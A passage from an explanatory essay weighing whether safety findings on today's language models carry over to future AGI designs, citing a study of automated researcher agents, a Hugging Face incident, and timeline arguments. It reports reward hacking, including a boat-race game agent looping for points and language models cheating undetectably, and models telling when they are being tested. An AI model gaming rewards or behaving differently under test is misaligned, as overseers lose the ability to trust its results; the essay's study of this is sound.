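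The timing also affects how long people would have to build new tools. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but Alexander says companies spent most of that time scaling up, which they have now done. He expects them to stick with language models until progress stops, then spend a few months trying alternatives they already know about. Any company that found a better design could quickly give it as much computing power as today's largest models have. Karnofsky's plan to wait for a working system and experiment on it might then leave months instead of years for the experiments.

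Automated researchers would help in those months, but less than the 2026 results suggest. A new design would probably fail in new ways that no existing test covers. Chen and colleagues also expect some failures to appear only after an agent has been working for days. Their agents made about 150 attempts of 30 minutes each. If each attempt took three days, five agents working in parallel would need about 90 days to make that many.

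### What current findings can show

If AGI will be a more powerful language model, experiments on today's models are direct evidence about systems related to it. In that case, the study by Chen and colleagues gives some reason to expect that people can measure and reduce known failures in AGI, and the Hugging Face incident gives some reason to expect failures that nobody measures in time. Both inferences go from less capable models to a more capable one. A method that still works on a model 4.7 times as large may not work on one that can always tell when it is being tested, which is again the problem of context change.

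If AGI will be a language model that keeps learning, the important question is whether its good behaviour lasts. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Researchers could run that experiment now, and a bad result would be a serious warning about such an AGI.

If Byrnes is right, we learn much less from the study. Chen and colleagues report that 74 percent of the agents' methods used the target model's own writing as training material. This approach works when a model can already produce a good answer and only has to do so more often. A brain-like AGI that had never learned to imitate people might have no good answers to reinforce.

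The incident would still be informative, because reward hacking isn't limited to language models. OpenAI recalls a game-playing program from about a decade earlier that had no language. It was supposed to win a boat race but instead went round collecting the same targets for points. If a simple game-player and a sophisticated language model both learned from rewards and both developed this fault, a brain-like system that learns from rewards will plausibly develop it too.

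Someone can therefore accept Byrnes's view, discount the successful treatments and still take the cheating seriously, as long as they judge both by the same standard, which is whether the finding depends on text or on rewards. By that standard, if researchers found a way to reward a language model that stopped it from cheating even when nobody could detect the cheating, and the method didn't rely on what the model had learned from human writing, Byrnes would have reason to try it on his design as well.
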